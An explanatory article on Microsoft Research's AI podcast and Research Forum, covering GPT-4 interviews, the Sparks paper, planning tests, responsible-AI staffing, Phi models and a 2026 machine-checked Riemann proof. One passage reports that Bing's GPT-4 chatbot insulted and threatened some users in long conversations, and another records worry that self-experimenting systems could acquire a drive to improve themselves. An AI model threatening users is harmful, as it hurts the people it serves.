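# The Microsoft Research Forum and the Microsoft Research Podcast on AI

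## The two series and what their recordings can show

Microsoft Research (MSR) is Microsoft's research organisation. Its staff work on computing and related fields, from algorithms and quantum computing to medicine and economics, in laboratories that include Redmond, New York City, Cambridge, Montreal and India. Besides papers and code, MSR publishes two series of recordings for people outside the company. The Microsoft Research Podcast consists of long interviews and conversations. The Microsoft Research Forum (the Research Forum) is an online series of short talks, which MSR began on 30 January 2024.

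Artificial intelligence (AI) has been the Forum's main subject from the start and a large part of the podcast since March 2023, when OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor, announced GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Some of MSR's researchers had used GPT-4 before its release, and they gave their views of it on the podcast.

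Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that can handle the range of tasks human thinking can, but the speakers do not agree on a definition. In a March 2024 podcast interview, for which Microsoft Research provides a transcript, the host Ashley Llorens took "general" to mean that a system can apply its reasoning and problem-solving to many tasks, including some it was not explicitly trained for. His guest Ida Momennejad, who works on both AI and cognitive neuroscience, answered that the concept supplies no criteria, and that people fill in different ones at different times, so some say they have already achieved AGI and others say nobody ever will. A claim that a model shows AGI, or the beginnings of it, means little until the speaker says which criteria they are using.

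A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare models. The score is misleading if the questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as editing files or running a program, rather than only answering questions. Responsible AI is Microsoft's name for its work on the harms, fairness, safety and social effects of AI. The term covers company procedure as well as research. At the Forum's launch, Microsoft Research (2024) described responsible AI as part of every engineering group and of the finance, security and legal teams.

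### The podcast

The podcast has several strands, each with its own theme and usually its own host. The most important for the early history is AI Frontiers, which Llorens, an AI scientist and engineer at MSR, hosted for a year. He opened the series in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) by promising conversations with "fellow researchers" about their first impressions of GPT-4 and the nature of intelligence. His first guest was Sébastien Bubeck, whose group had just published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (the Sparks paper), a study of an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft Research lists nine episodes of the series.

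| Guest | Date | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sébastien Bubeck | 23 March 2023 | GPT-4 and the "physics of AI" |
| Peter Lee | 30 March 2023 | Health care and the future of research |
| Ece Kamar | 13 April 2023 | Models and the systems around them |
| Emre Kiciman, Amit Sharma | 8 June 2023 | Causal reasoning |
| Sriram Rajamani | Between June and September 2023 | AI in India and beyond |
| Ahmed Awadallah | 14 September 2023 | The future of scale |
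| Hanna Wallach | 28 September 2023 | Measuring and mitigating harms |
| Chris Bishop | 18 December 2023 | Deep learning |
| Ida Momennejad | 28 March 2024 | Rethinking intelligence |

The episode with Lee, the head of MSR, runs for 37 minutes, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). Episodes in later strands are longer, and Microsoft Research lists the full episodes it released between August and December 2025 at 52 to 78 minutes. The intended listener seems to be someone interested in technology but not trained in machine learning. Momennejad, for instance, interrupts her account of an experiment to explain "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

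Microsoft Research publishes transcripts of the interviews, which are easy to search and quote but not exact. The Bubeck transcript has him saying that "all our series were fine-tuned" to the single example of intelligence that nature had provided, when he almost certainly said "theories". A little later, the phrase "starts feigning" appears in a passage about GPT-4 failing. The Momennejad transcript is more carefully edited, with the editors' insertions in square brackets, and a time-coded version lets readers find any sentence in the recording. For the early episodes, it is worth checking a striking phrase against the audio before relying on it.

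MSR has used the name "AI Frontiers" for three things: Llorens's interview series, a research lab under Ece Kamar, and a panel at the first Research Forum. In September 2026 the lab moved into Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models and consumer AI products. The panel, in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), brought together Llorens, Kamar, Awadallah from the AI Frontiers lab, and Bubeck, who by then worked at GenAI, another Microsoft group. All but Llorens had been guests on the interview series the year before, so it is easy to attribute a remark to the wrong occasion.

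MSR kept making podcasts about AI after Llorens's last interview. Gretchen Huizinga interviewed Rafah Hosn, a product manager in the AI Frontiers lab, for *Ideas*, a strand on the broader questions behind technical work. Kathleen Sullivan of MSR hosted *AI Testing and Evaluation*, in which experts from fields such as genome editing and cybersecurity helped explore what AI governance could learn from how those fields test things. In 2025 Lee hosted "The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited". Microsoft Research lists doctors from two Californian university hospitals as its first guests.

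The newest strand relevant to general intelligence is "The Shape of Things to Come", from Doug Burger, a research lead at Microsoft Research (MSR). MSR released a trailer on 3 March 2026 and the first full episode, *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, on 23 March. In it, Burger, Nicolò Fusi of MSR and Subutai Ahmad of the company Numenta compared language models with the human brain. Since then the podcast has turned partly to careers. In *Called to serve* (2026), the program manager Weishung Liu talked to the lab director Chris White about what led him to his work. *Learn the rules*, released on 3 November 2026, is about the research manager Mike Walker's years in hacker culture, cybersecurity and AI.

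### The Research Forum

Microsoft Research runs two to four Forum episodes a year. They are free, entirely online and open to anyone without registration. Each combines pre-recorded talks with a live text chat in which many of the speakers answer questions. The talks stay available afterwards with transcripts and links to papers, project pages and toolkits, but the chat does not.

The first season had five episodes. The first, in January 2024, covered new models, ways to evaluate them, and AI in science. According to Microsoft Research, the second was about health care and the natural sciences, the third about globally inclusive AI, and the fourth about models that handle both images and text, new benchmarks, and a new kind of computer. The fifth, on 25 February 2025, was mainly about medicine and agents.

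Season 2 began nearly seven months later. According to Microsoft Research, its first episode aired on 24 September 2025 and its second on 9 December, with talks on subjects as different as publicly verifiable elections and faster reconstruction of MRI scans. The third episode followed on 3 March 2026 and the fourth on 14 May. A different person from Microsoft Research presented each episode: Maya Murad, Karen Easterbrook, Anson Ho and Yash Lara.

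After the May episode, the Microsoft Research archive held 56 items, up from 45 in December 2025. The increase matches the six talks from March and the five from May. The same arithmetic gives 35 items for season 1 and 21 for season 2. The shortest season 2 talk, on automating work in a software repository, runs 4 minutes 43 seconds, and the longest runs just under 14 minutes. Of the 21 talks, 17 run between six and ten minutes, which is long enough to present a method and a result or two but leaves little time to discuss objections.

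No fifth episode of season 2 seems to have aired by the autumn. The Forum's web page (Microsoft Research, 2025), last edited on 6 August 2026, still listed the May episode as the latest on 4 October. This gap does not necessarily mean that MSR had dropped the series, since the break between the seasons was longer.

### From "general AI" to "real-world impact"

Microsoft Research has changed how it describes the Forum. The original version of its *The Next Era of AI Research* described the Forum as "a continuous exchange of ideas about research in the era of general AI". By March 2026, Microsoft Research was describing it as a series "highlighting purposeful research and its real-world impact", with products, open-source software and "positive change for society" among its themes. Later that year, it shortened this to "research with real-world impact", with no mention of general AI.

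The agendas changed as well. Lee opened the first episode with a keynote that looked back on 2023 as a year of "emerging sparks of artificial general intelligence", and the AI Frontiers panel followed. Then came five short talks:

- a way to make a language model more accurate by simplifying some of its layers
- the evaluation of large models
- the prediction of protein structures
- how AI tools affect people's decisions
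- an image generator with some sense of local culture

The May 2026 episode had five talks and no keynote or panel. Three of the talks were about agents: MagenticLite, which runs agents on small models; GitHub Agentic Workflows, for use in software repositories; and Interwhen, which checks an agent's reasoning while the agent is working. The other two covered a method for fine-tuning language models and how to steer the disruption AI brings. No talk title from January 2024 mentioned agents.

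There is little evidence that this was a retreat, with MSR promoting AGI in 2024 and reconsidering by 2026. The original wording was never settled. MSR's own announcement of the first episode used the phrase "in the era of AI", without "general", to describe research, and so did the title of Lee's keynote. The talk of impact also began before season 2. In February 2025, the version of Microsoft Research's *The Next Era of AI Research* for the fifth episode already opened with the claim that research advances were "driving real-world impact faster than ever".

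The format probably explains part of the rest. In January 2024 the references to AGI came from the keynote and the panel, where senior people speak about the direction of the field, while the short talks covered particular methods and tools. MSR dropped the keynote and the panel in season 2, which removed most of the general talk, regardless of anyone's views on AGI. The Forum has not become a product showcase, though. Two of the six talks in March 2026 presented mathematical methods for training language models, which are far from any product. In the same month, Burger's podcast directly addressed whether machines will ever be intelligent.

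The new wording is decent evidence of how MSR wants outsiders to see the Forum, and the new agenda is decent evidence of which work it now chooses to present, namely agents and tools that people can use. Neither can establish that MSR's researchers changed their minds about general intelligence, or that the organisation works on it less. That would require the researchers' own statements from the start and end of the period, or figures on staff and computing power.

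### Weighing what the researchers say

Microsoft employs nearly all the speakers, pays for the production and has a commercial interest in AI looking useful. On the AI Frontiers series, a colleague also asks the questions. When Bubeck described his astonishment at GPT-4, Llorens replied that he had had "a very similar reaction". A week later Llorens interviewed the head of the organisation he worked for. The producers also take a position on one of the larger questions before any guest speaks, because the standard introduction, which MSR used from the first episode to the last, says that models like GPT-4 mark "a phase change for artificial intelligence".

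Outsiders who might challenge a Forum speaker do so in the live chat, the only part that viewers cannot look up later. The archive therefore doesn't show how well a speaker answered a hard question about the data, or whether they answered it at all. Strands with outside guests, such as "AI Testing and Evaluation" and "The Shape of Things to Come", are somewhat less closed, though Microsoft Research still picks the guests.

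The recordings are very good evidence of what named researchers chose to say in public on a particular date, in their own words and at some length. This makes them useful to anyone who wants to know what people close to GPT-4 expected in 2023, because a dated transcript is much harder to improve in hindsight than a memory. They are weak evidence that the claims are true, though how weak depends on the claim. Momennejad's account of how language models did on planning tasks summarises a study that MSR links to from the episode, so a doubtful listener can read it. Listeners have no way to check Bubeck's recollection of the night GPT-4 convinced him that it understood something. The Sparks paper falls between these two cases. It is public, but the early version of GPT-4 that it examined was not, so outsiders could not rerun its tests on the same model.

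Statements that go against the employer's interest deserve more weight than the rest, and the recordings contain quite a few. Llorens conceded in the last episode of his series that humanity is "not very good at measuring general intelligence, especially in machines". Momennejad told him that AGI in the absolute sense, as a system that covers every kind of intelligence, "might be untenable". In an October 2026 episode, the MSR researcher Jennifer Neville discusses the "surprising failures" that make complex work hard for AI. MSR had no commercial reason to include such remarks in its podcast, which makes it more likely that the speakers meant them. They could still be wrong, and a limitation that a researcher described accurately in 2023 may no longer exist.

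## Podcast interviews about GPT-4 and general intelligence

*The Physics of AI with Sébastien Bubeck* (2023), the first episode of Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers series, came out nine days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. Bubeck told Llorens that he had never expected to see "a real artificial intelligence" in his lifetime but now believed he had. He and his colleagues had begun by testing the model on mathematical puzzles and poetry, and Peter Lee had asked for an analysis of the rapper Black Thought. The answers were good, but Bubeck kept suspecting that the model was matching patterns in text from the internet.

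### The unicorn and the trouble with benchmarks

He changed his mind one night when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn, an animal his three-year-old daughter loved. He asked for it in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code, so the model had to build the animal out of shapes and coordinates. The drawing was crude and abstract, but it had the parts of a unicorn, including the horn and the tail.

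Bubeck was confident that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, so he ruled out copying. He was also thinking of older image classifiers, which could label a photograph "cat" and then change the label after a tiny alteration to the picture. Researchers took this as a sign that the classifiers had no concept of a cat. Bubeck decided that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn".

One drawing is weak evidence for that. A follow-up test in the Sparks paper is stronger evidence. The team deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, and GPT-4 placed the new horn on the head. Copying doesn't easily explain that result. It suggests that the model could connect lines of code with the parts of an animal, which is a real ability, though far from general intelligence.

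Bubeck had several reasons for asking odd questions instead of running benchmarks. One was contamination. Google had put a hidden code in BIG-bench, a large suite of tests, so that researchers could tell whether a model had trained on the files, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Another was that the benchmarks were too easy, and he said GPT-4 "crushes all of them".

Exams for people had a different flaw as tests of GPT-4. The model passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the website hosting the interviews. But an interviewer assumes that a good candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not. Tasks with no single right answer were also hard to score. If a benchmark asks for a film review and the model writes a better one than the human example, a score based on similarity to the example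 will go down.

The arguments about contamination and hidden assumptions are both strong. "Too easy" was an exaggeration even then, as the team's own figures show.

### The Sparks paper

Bubeck and 13 co-authors took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. It covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The researchers gave GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, coding, drawing, music, using tools and understanding other people's beliefs. Most of the paper's roughly 155 pages consist of single prompts with the model's answers and commentary. They concluded that GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

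The paper includes some conventional scores. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 82%, against 65% for an earlier OpenAI model. HumanEval was already public, so the team also used 100 newer problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. GPT-4 solved 38% of these on its first attempt, almost exactly the average for the site's human users. It did slightly worse than users on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones, of which it solved about 11%. These results were remarkable for a language model in 2023, but they don't fit Bubeck's remark to Llorens that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding".

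Critics objected to the method more than to the individual results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, complained that outsiders could examine neither the model nor its training data. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the *New York Times* that companies were using the research paper format for publicity. The reliance on selected examples is at least as serious a problem, because a reader who sees one good answer can't tell how often the model would answer similar questions badly.

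"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" had conceded much of this. It called its approach subjective and informal, and said it might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. It also warned that the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further for safety, might answer differently. The paper is best read as a report from early users, who correctly saw that the model could do far more kinds of things than its predecessors. Whether GPT-4 was an "early version of AGI" depends on the definition, and it failed parts of the one the paper chose, notably planning and learning from experience.

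Llorens's next two guests, Lee and Ece Kamar, were both co-authors, so the first three interviews do not provide three independent opinions. Lee talked mainly about medicine, the subject of his forthcoming book about GPT-4. Kamar discussed the systems that engineers build around a model, a useful corrective to an earlier episode that had treated the model almost as a finished mind.

### Why a word predictor might become intelligent

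Bubeck also had a theory of how this had happened. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its data well. In the process, the network learns structure that its designers didn't specify. An image classifier, for example, develops detectors for edges because images are made of edges. He suggested that GPT-4's data was so large and varied that "the only latent structure that unifies all of this data is intelligence". He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and expected researchers to spend years, perhaps decades, working out whether it was true.

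Bubeck's evidence was a small Microsoft Research experiment called LEGO. As he described it, one network trains only on systems of linear equations with three variables, and a second trains on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Only the second can handle four or five variables, even though Wikipedia looks like a distraction. He argued that varied data forces a network to find general components of reasoning, which it can then recombine.

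The published LEGO study, by Yi Zhang, Bubeck and others in 2022, supports a more modest claim. It used chains of simple symbolic assignments, and a network already trained on ordinary text learned them better. But the researchers traced the benefit to particular patterns of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. One such pattern links identical symbols. Such a pattern is useful for reasoning, but calling it a component of intelligence is an overstatement.

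Chris Bishop reached a similar view through a more mathematical argument. In Microsoft Research's *A deep dive into deep learning with Ashley Llorens and Chris Bishop*, he explained that the best way to compress data without loss is to learn the process that generates it. A model that predicts the next word as well as possible is therefore "forced to effectively understand the meaning". However, this argument applies to the best possible predictor and doesn't establish how close GPT-4 came to being one.

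Bubeck wanted to understand GPT-4 as a physicist would, through small controlled experiments and simple mathematical models. He said that trying to understand GPT-4 by looking at GPT-4 was like trying to understand the phases of water by staring at a waterfall.

### Lowercase and uppercase AGI

Near the end, Llorens distinguished a "lowercase" general intelligence, meaning systems that generalise more widely, from the capital-letter AGI that the field treated almost as a sacred cow. Bubeck adopted the terms. GPT-4 had the lowercase kind, he said, because it could discuss and reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people. For the uppercase kind it lacked two things:

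- **Memory.** Every session started from nothing, and Bubeck admitted to some disappointment that the model forgot their good times together.
- **Continued learning.** A user who explained a new programming interface today would have to explain it again tomorrow, unless the developer retrained the model.

"If it had that, I think it would qualify as uppercase AGI," he said. He did not require a system to have a body. He also did not require it to cope with every environment or act optimally, since humans do neither.

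The first gap has largely closed. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to draw on past chats, and other developers followed. These features store text and add the relevant parts to the model's input. That is enough for Bubeck's example, because a saved description of the interface will still be available the next day.

It is less clear whether today's systems meet Bubeck's standard for continued learning. Saved notes don't change the network's parameters, and developers still improve their models mainly by training and releasing new versions. If Bubeck meant learning from the user's point of view, as his example suggests, today's systems come close. But his mention of retraining suggests that he meant a change in the network itself.

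### A puzzle that needs planning

Bubeck's favourite demonstration of GPT-4's limits used the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 21 + 567 = 588. The model must reach a given new total by changing one digit. If the target is 594, either the first product has to rise from 21 to 27 or the second from 567 to 573.

| Digit to change | What would have to be true | Possible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 3 in 3 × 7 | ? × 7 = 27 | No |
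| The 7 in 3 × 7 | 3 × ? = 27 | Yes, with 9 |
| Either digit of 21 | ? × 27 = 573 | No |
| Either digit of 27 | 21 × ? = 573 | No |

The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to try the options before naming one. GPT-4 produced its answer word by word and tended to name a digit at once. The wrong guess then became part of the text from which it predicted the next words, or "part of its truth", as Bubeck put it, and GPT-4 generated text justifying it.

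The Sparks paper had already suggested a remedy. When GPT-4 had to give the result of a sum like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 immediately, it was right 58% of the time. When the team told it to write out the steps, it got every sum right, even with numbers up to 40. From late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, which includes trying an option and backtracking if it fails. Current reasoning models routinely solve puzzles of this size.

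Bubeck had said that a model would need "a slightly different system" for producing text to be able to plan and revisit mistakes. He was right that a change was needed, but it turned out to be smaller than his wording suggests. Models that can do this still write one word at a time, and have learned to write many more words before giving a final answer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

When Llorens asked what would be left to measure once every test was too easy, Bubeck suggested discovering new knowledge, particularly proving theorems that humans could not prove. He said this would be a demonstration with "no ambiguity". GPT-4 could not do it. He thought it plausible that a later system would, but gave no date.

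He then imagined that GPT-5 had proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but that no human could understand the concepts in the proof. He supposed that the hypothesis would then be proven, but asked, "is that really what we human beings wanted?"

Much of this happened on 20 November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper for human readers.

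The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and it already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Several separate programs then checked the logic, including two that have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

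The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the document. Kevin Buzzard, who had set out the criteria for the check, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted from *The Register* by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*). A written version would not help much yet, since it would be about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first put the length at more than 250,000 pages and then called that figure a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

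Bubeck imagined a proof that no human could understand, whereas the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one that nobody has understood yet. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), produced by a reading project, already maps the proof into 14 components. The proof first establishes a bound on certain sums over primes, then shows that a zero in the wrong place would violate that bound, so no such zero can exist. The second step uses fairly familiar analysis, and the first is the difficult one.

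Twelve days after the release, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on other people's simplifications. She states that she does not derive one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. People seem to be making quick progress in understanding, starting with the easier parts.

Two months before the proof, twenty-five Fields Medalists had given a prominent answer to Bubeck's question about what people wanted. They signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major open problems, but called this "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. A famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could solve it without finding new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. The signatories feared that getting many true-or-false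 answers quickly would cut that process short.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He pointed out that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one mathematician could absorb. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so Alpöge's code doesn't count as one. That seems too strict, because the same argument would become a proof on the day somebody followed it, even though its logic hadn't changed.

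Bubeck's remark holds up well as a forecast. He got the problem, the language and the trouble with understanding right when GPT-4 still made mistakes in addition. A week before the announcement, forecasters still did not expect a solution until 2035, according to a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Bubeck gave an example without a date, so he deserves more credit for imagination than for timing. The result was also less purely the work of AI than the one he described. Torres notes that Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, so it is a poor test of what the model could have done alone.

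### Simulators, internet access and goals

Within days, Bubeck's excitement about GPT-4 gave way to some worry about the speed of progress. His most specific concern was about his own proposal for the next advance. He thought a model that learns only from human text would struggle to discover new facts, so he proposed connecting it to a simulator during training and letting it run experiments, as a baby does with a ball. But an experiment might also mean running code or using the internet, and he asked whether people really wanted to give such access to systems that might become superhuman.

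He added that GPT-4 had no motivation beyond producing the next word, but that a system that ran its own experiments might acquire one, such as a drive to improve itself. Llorens replied that the need for "serious sandboxing or alignment" began with goal-directed agents. Sandboxing means confining a program so that it cannot affect anything outside. Neither explained how such safeguards would work.

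Bishop later looked forward to a similar combination of model and tools, a "super copilot" that would run simulations for scientists and perhaps experiments in automated laboratories. The main difference is that a scientist decides what Bishop's system is for. Models that run code and search the web are now ordinary products.

### Momennejad's tests and the comparison with the brain

Ida Momennejad, the last guest of the series, had tested planning far more systematically than the Sparks team. In a 2023 study called CogEval, she and her colleagues adapted psychology experiments that test whether people and animals form a mental map of their surroundings. A prompt might describe a set of rooms, the doors between them and where the rewards were. The model then had to find a route, or change its plan after a door closed or a reward moved. Other versions replaced the rooms with a network of people.

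The team ran eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA. They varied the shape of the map, the kind of story and the temperature setting, and repeated each condition 30 times. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

Some models did well on simple maps. On more complex ones they invented doors, took needlessly long routes or went in loops. Momennejad and her colleagues concluded that the models showed no general ability to plan, and that their successes on easy maps probably came from something simpler than a mental map. This is better evidence than a selection of good answers because it includes the failures. The finding applies to the models of 2023, before developers began training them to reason at length.

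Momennejad and Bubeck disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Both thought GPT-4 planned badly, and both rejected the idea of an intelligence that covers everything. They disagreed about whether a system that plans badly should be called generally intelligent. Hamid Palangi co-authored both papers and evidently saw no contradiction in publishing the two sets of findings in the same year.

Emre Kiciman and Amit Sharma reported similarly mixed results on cause and effect. In their tests, GPT-4 identified which of two variables causes the other with 97% accuracy, well ahead of earlier methods, but it also failed in ways they could not predict. Ahmed Awadallah's work suggested that size is not the only way to make a model more capable. His team's Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations as well as its answers.

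Bubeck had hoped that a second example of intelligence, alongside the one evolution produced, would help researchers define the word. Burger took up that comparison in his 2026 episode, *Will machines ever be intelligent?* Ahmad's company, Numenta, bases its AI research on theories of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

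## The first Forum's keynote and panel, January 2024

Peter Lee opened the first Research Forum with a keynote called *Research in the Era of AI*, which he began with an example from biology. By the end of the 1700s, he said, biologists knew that living things consist of cells but not where cells come from. A popular theory was that cells crystallised out of living fluids, and research on it even produced some useful medicine. Robert Remak proposed instead that cells divide, and in Lee's telling Rudolf Virchow then observed it. (Historians usually credit Remak with the observations as well.) The discovery ended whole lines of research, and anyone who wanted to be a biologist now needed a microscope.

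Lee thought large language models had put computer scientists in the same position. Many were finding parts of their work obsolete, and their new microscope was a combination of huge datasets, computing power and training software. The comparison fits the equipment better than the science. Virchow's generation learned where cells come from, but Lee admitted that researchers could not fully explain where GPT-4's apparent abilities came from. Researchers also needed OpenAI's permission to study GPT-4 before its release, whereas a university could buy its own microscope.

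### Secret work on GPT-4

MSR got that permission towards the end of 2022, on condition of secrecy. Lee said his researchers worked in secret for several weeks, which was "exceptionally unusual" because MSR does almost all its research with outsiders, mostly at universities. They could not speak publicly about the model until OpenAI announced it in March 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and outside researchers started to examine its safety. Meanwhile, some of MSR's best people were working out the risks of putting GPT-4 into Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Lee said they had to "remain silent" during the public debate, and other researchers noticed.

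This is the most candid part of the keynote. For about three and a half months, some of the people who knew most about the next model's risks took no part in the public discussion of them. Microsoft launched its new Bing on 7 February 2023 but did not confirm that it ran on GPT-4 until five weeks later. During those weeks, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users in long conversations, and Microsoft limited chats to five turns. Wider outside testing might have caught this behavior earlier, though it would also have made a leak more likely.

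### Responsible AI in "every engineering group"

Lee said that hundreds of people at Microsoft now worked on responsible AI. The company had moved from having a single organisation for this work to integrating it into "literally every engineering group".

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, published the previous spring, gives a less flattering account of the same change. It reports that the company's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut the team to about seven in October 2022. On 6 March 2023, eight days before OpenAI announced GPT-4, it told the remaining members that it was closing the team. They had recently been identifying the risks of using OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products.

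Platformer obtained audio of the October meeting. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider the cuts, but he declined. He said the team wasn't going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into the individual product teams.

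Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. On the day of the GPT-4 announcement, Meyer (2023) reported the same defence in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*.

Lee and Montgomery described much the same policy, and Lee's claim is probably accurate about the organisation chart, but it doesn't show whether the people in the product groups can delay a product. The closed team had worked out what the general principles meant for particular designs, and a former member said that product staff often couldn't tell how the principles applied. The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles, and had suggested blocking the artists' names from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft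 launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Neither Lee nor Microsoft, in its statement, gave figures on how often reviewers had delayed or changed a release, which would have been a better answer than growth in staff.

### Kamar's pyramid

Microsoft Research's transcript of the panel discussion that followed begins with Llorens asking his three colleagues what they hoped AI would do. Awadallah wanted systems that could act in the digital and physical world, with guarantees that they would do what the user intended. Kamar wanted a long-term collaborator with a memory and an understanding of her goals. Bubeck hoped that AI would show how the human mind works. He called the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a "terrible analogy" for the brain, but thought the two might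 still end up with similar abilities.

Kamar had recently taken charge of AI Frontiers, a new lab that Microsoft Research dates to October 2023. She described its projects as layers of an "intelligence pyramid".

Base models are at the bottom and can do a little of everything. Her example was Phi, MSR's family of small language models. She expected developers to choose from a library that included both Phi and GPT-4.

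The next layer is specialisation, where developers train a base model further for a particular skill or subject. Awadallah's Orca, which learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, is an example. He stressed that his team was trying to teach Orca how to solve problems rather than give it new knowledge.

The next level up is orchestration, which means getting several agents to work together. AutoGen, the lab's open-source orchestration software, splits a complex task among agents that each have their own role and instructions, and possibly their own model. In an example from Lee's keynote, one agent works with the user, another watches for mistakes, and a human does further checks. Kamar said developers turned to orchestration when a single prompt was too unreliable for the job. AutoGen had collected about 15,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, in under a month.

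Kamar also wanted every layer to learn from use, which Bubeck had already said GPT-4 couldn't do. She wanted new kinds of evaluation too, because a team moving this fast needed "headlights". Testing a model alone can't show whether the model, the prompts and the agents work well together, so the lab would have to test the combined system as well. Besmira Nushi, from the same lab, gave a talk on evaluation later in the episode.

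The lab seems to have actually planned its work around the pyramid. In July 2024 its Microsoft Research web page, *Mission of AI Frontiers*, listed foundation models, platform capabilities and evaluation as its areas of work. Learning from use has proved the hardest part, and in September 2026 Microsoft Research still described long-running agents that learn and adapt as a capability gap the lab had to close.

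The second layer was less certain than Kamar made it sound. In the keynote, Lee had called the role of specialisation a "mystery". MSR had found that GPT-4, given carefully designed prompts, beat every existing specialist model in medicine, so it wasn't obvious that AI needed specialised medical training. He also saw hints that specialised training could damage other abilities, and cited a study in which a small amount of training made a model forget Harry Potter. The study is poor evidence for this, because the training was intended to make the model forget.

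### The thousandfold saving

Bubeck saw GPT-4 as proof that a very large network, trained on a lot of data with a lot of computing power, could show something like human reasoning. He used the Phi models to test which of these were necessary. Phi-1.5 had 1.3 billion parameters and Phi-2 had 2.7 billion, far fewer than the leading models of the time.

He said the secret was in the title of the first Phi paper, "Textbooks Are All You Need". A model learns more from a text if predicting the next word takes reasoning, and textbooks contain more reasoning per page than novels do. He claimed that a model trained on data of "textbook quality" could reach a given level on benchmarks with a thousandth of the computing power. He conceded that the term was "a little bit fuzzy". There are no textbooks for common sense, for instance, so his team had to create some.

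He did not say which models he was comparing, but figures in the first Phi paper allow a rough check. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed. Phi-1 had 1.3 billion parameters and went through its dataset of 7 billion tokens about eight times, processing just over 50 billion tokens in all. WizardCoder, a rival with a similar score on the HumanEval programming test, had 16 billion parameters and a dataset of about a trillion tokens, so it took about 240 times as much computing. Counting Phi-1's dataset only once raises that figure to more than 1,700. Neither figure includes the computing used to build GPT-3.5, the larger OpenAI model that wrote Phi's synthetic textbooks and exercises and on which the saving therefore depended.

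Many researchers suspected that the benchmark scores were inflated. Four months before the panel, Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford had published a parody, "Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need", about a tiny model that gets perfect scores because it was trained on the test questions. The Phi-1 team had anticipated this complaint. They had removed the training exercises most similar to HumanEval problems, more than 40% of the total, and the retrained model still beat a much larger one.

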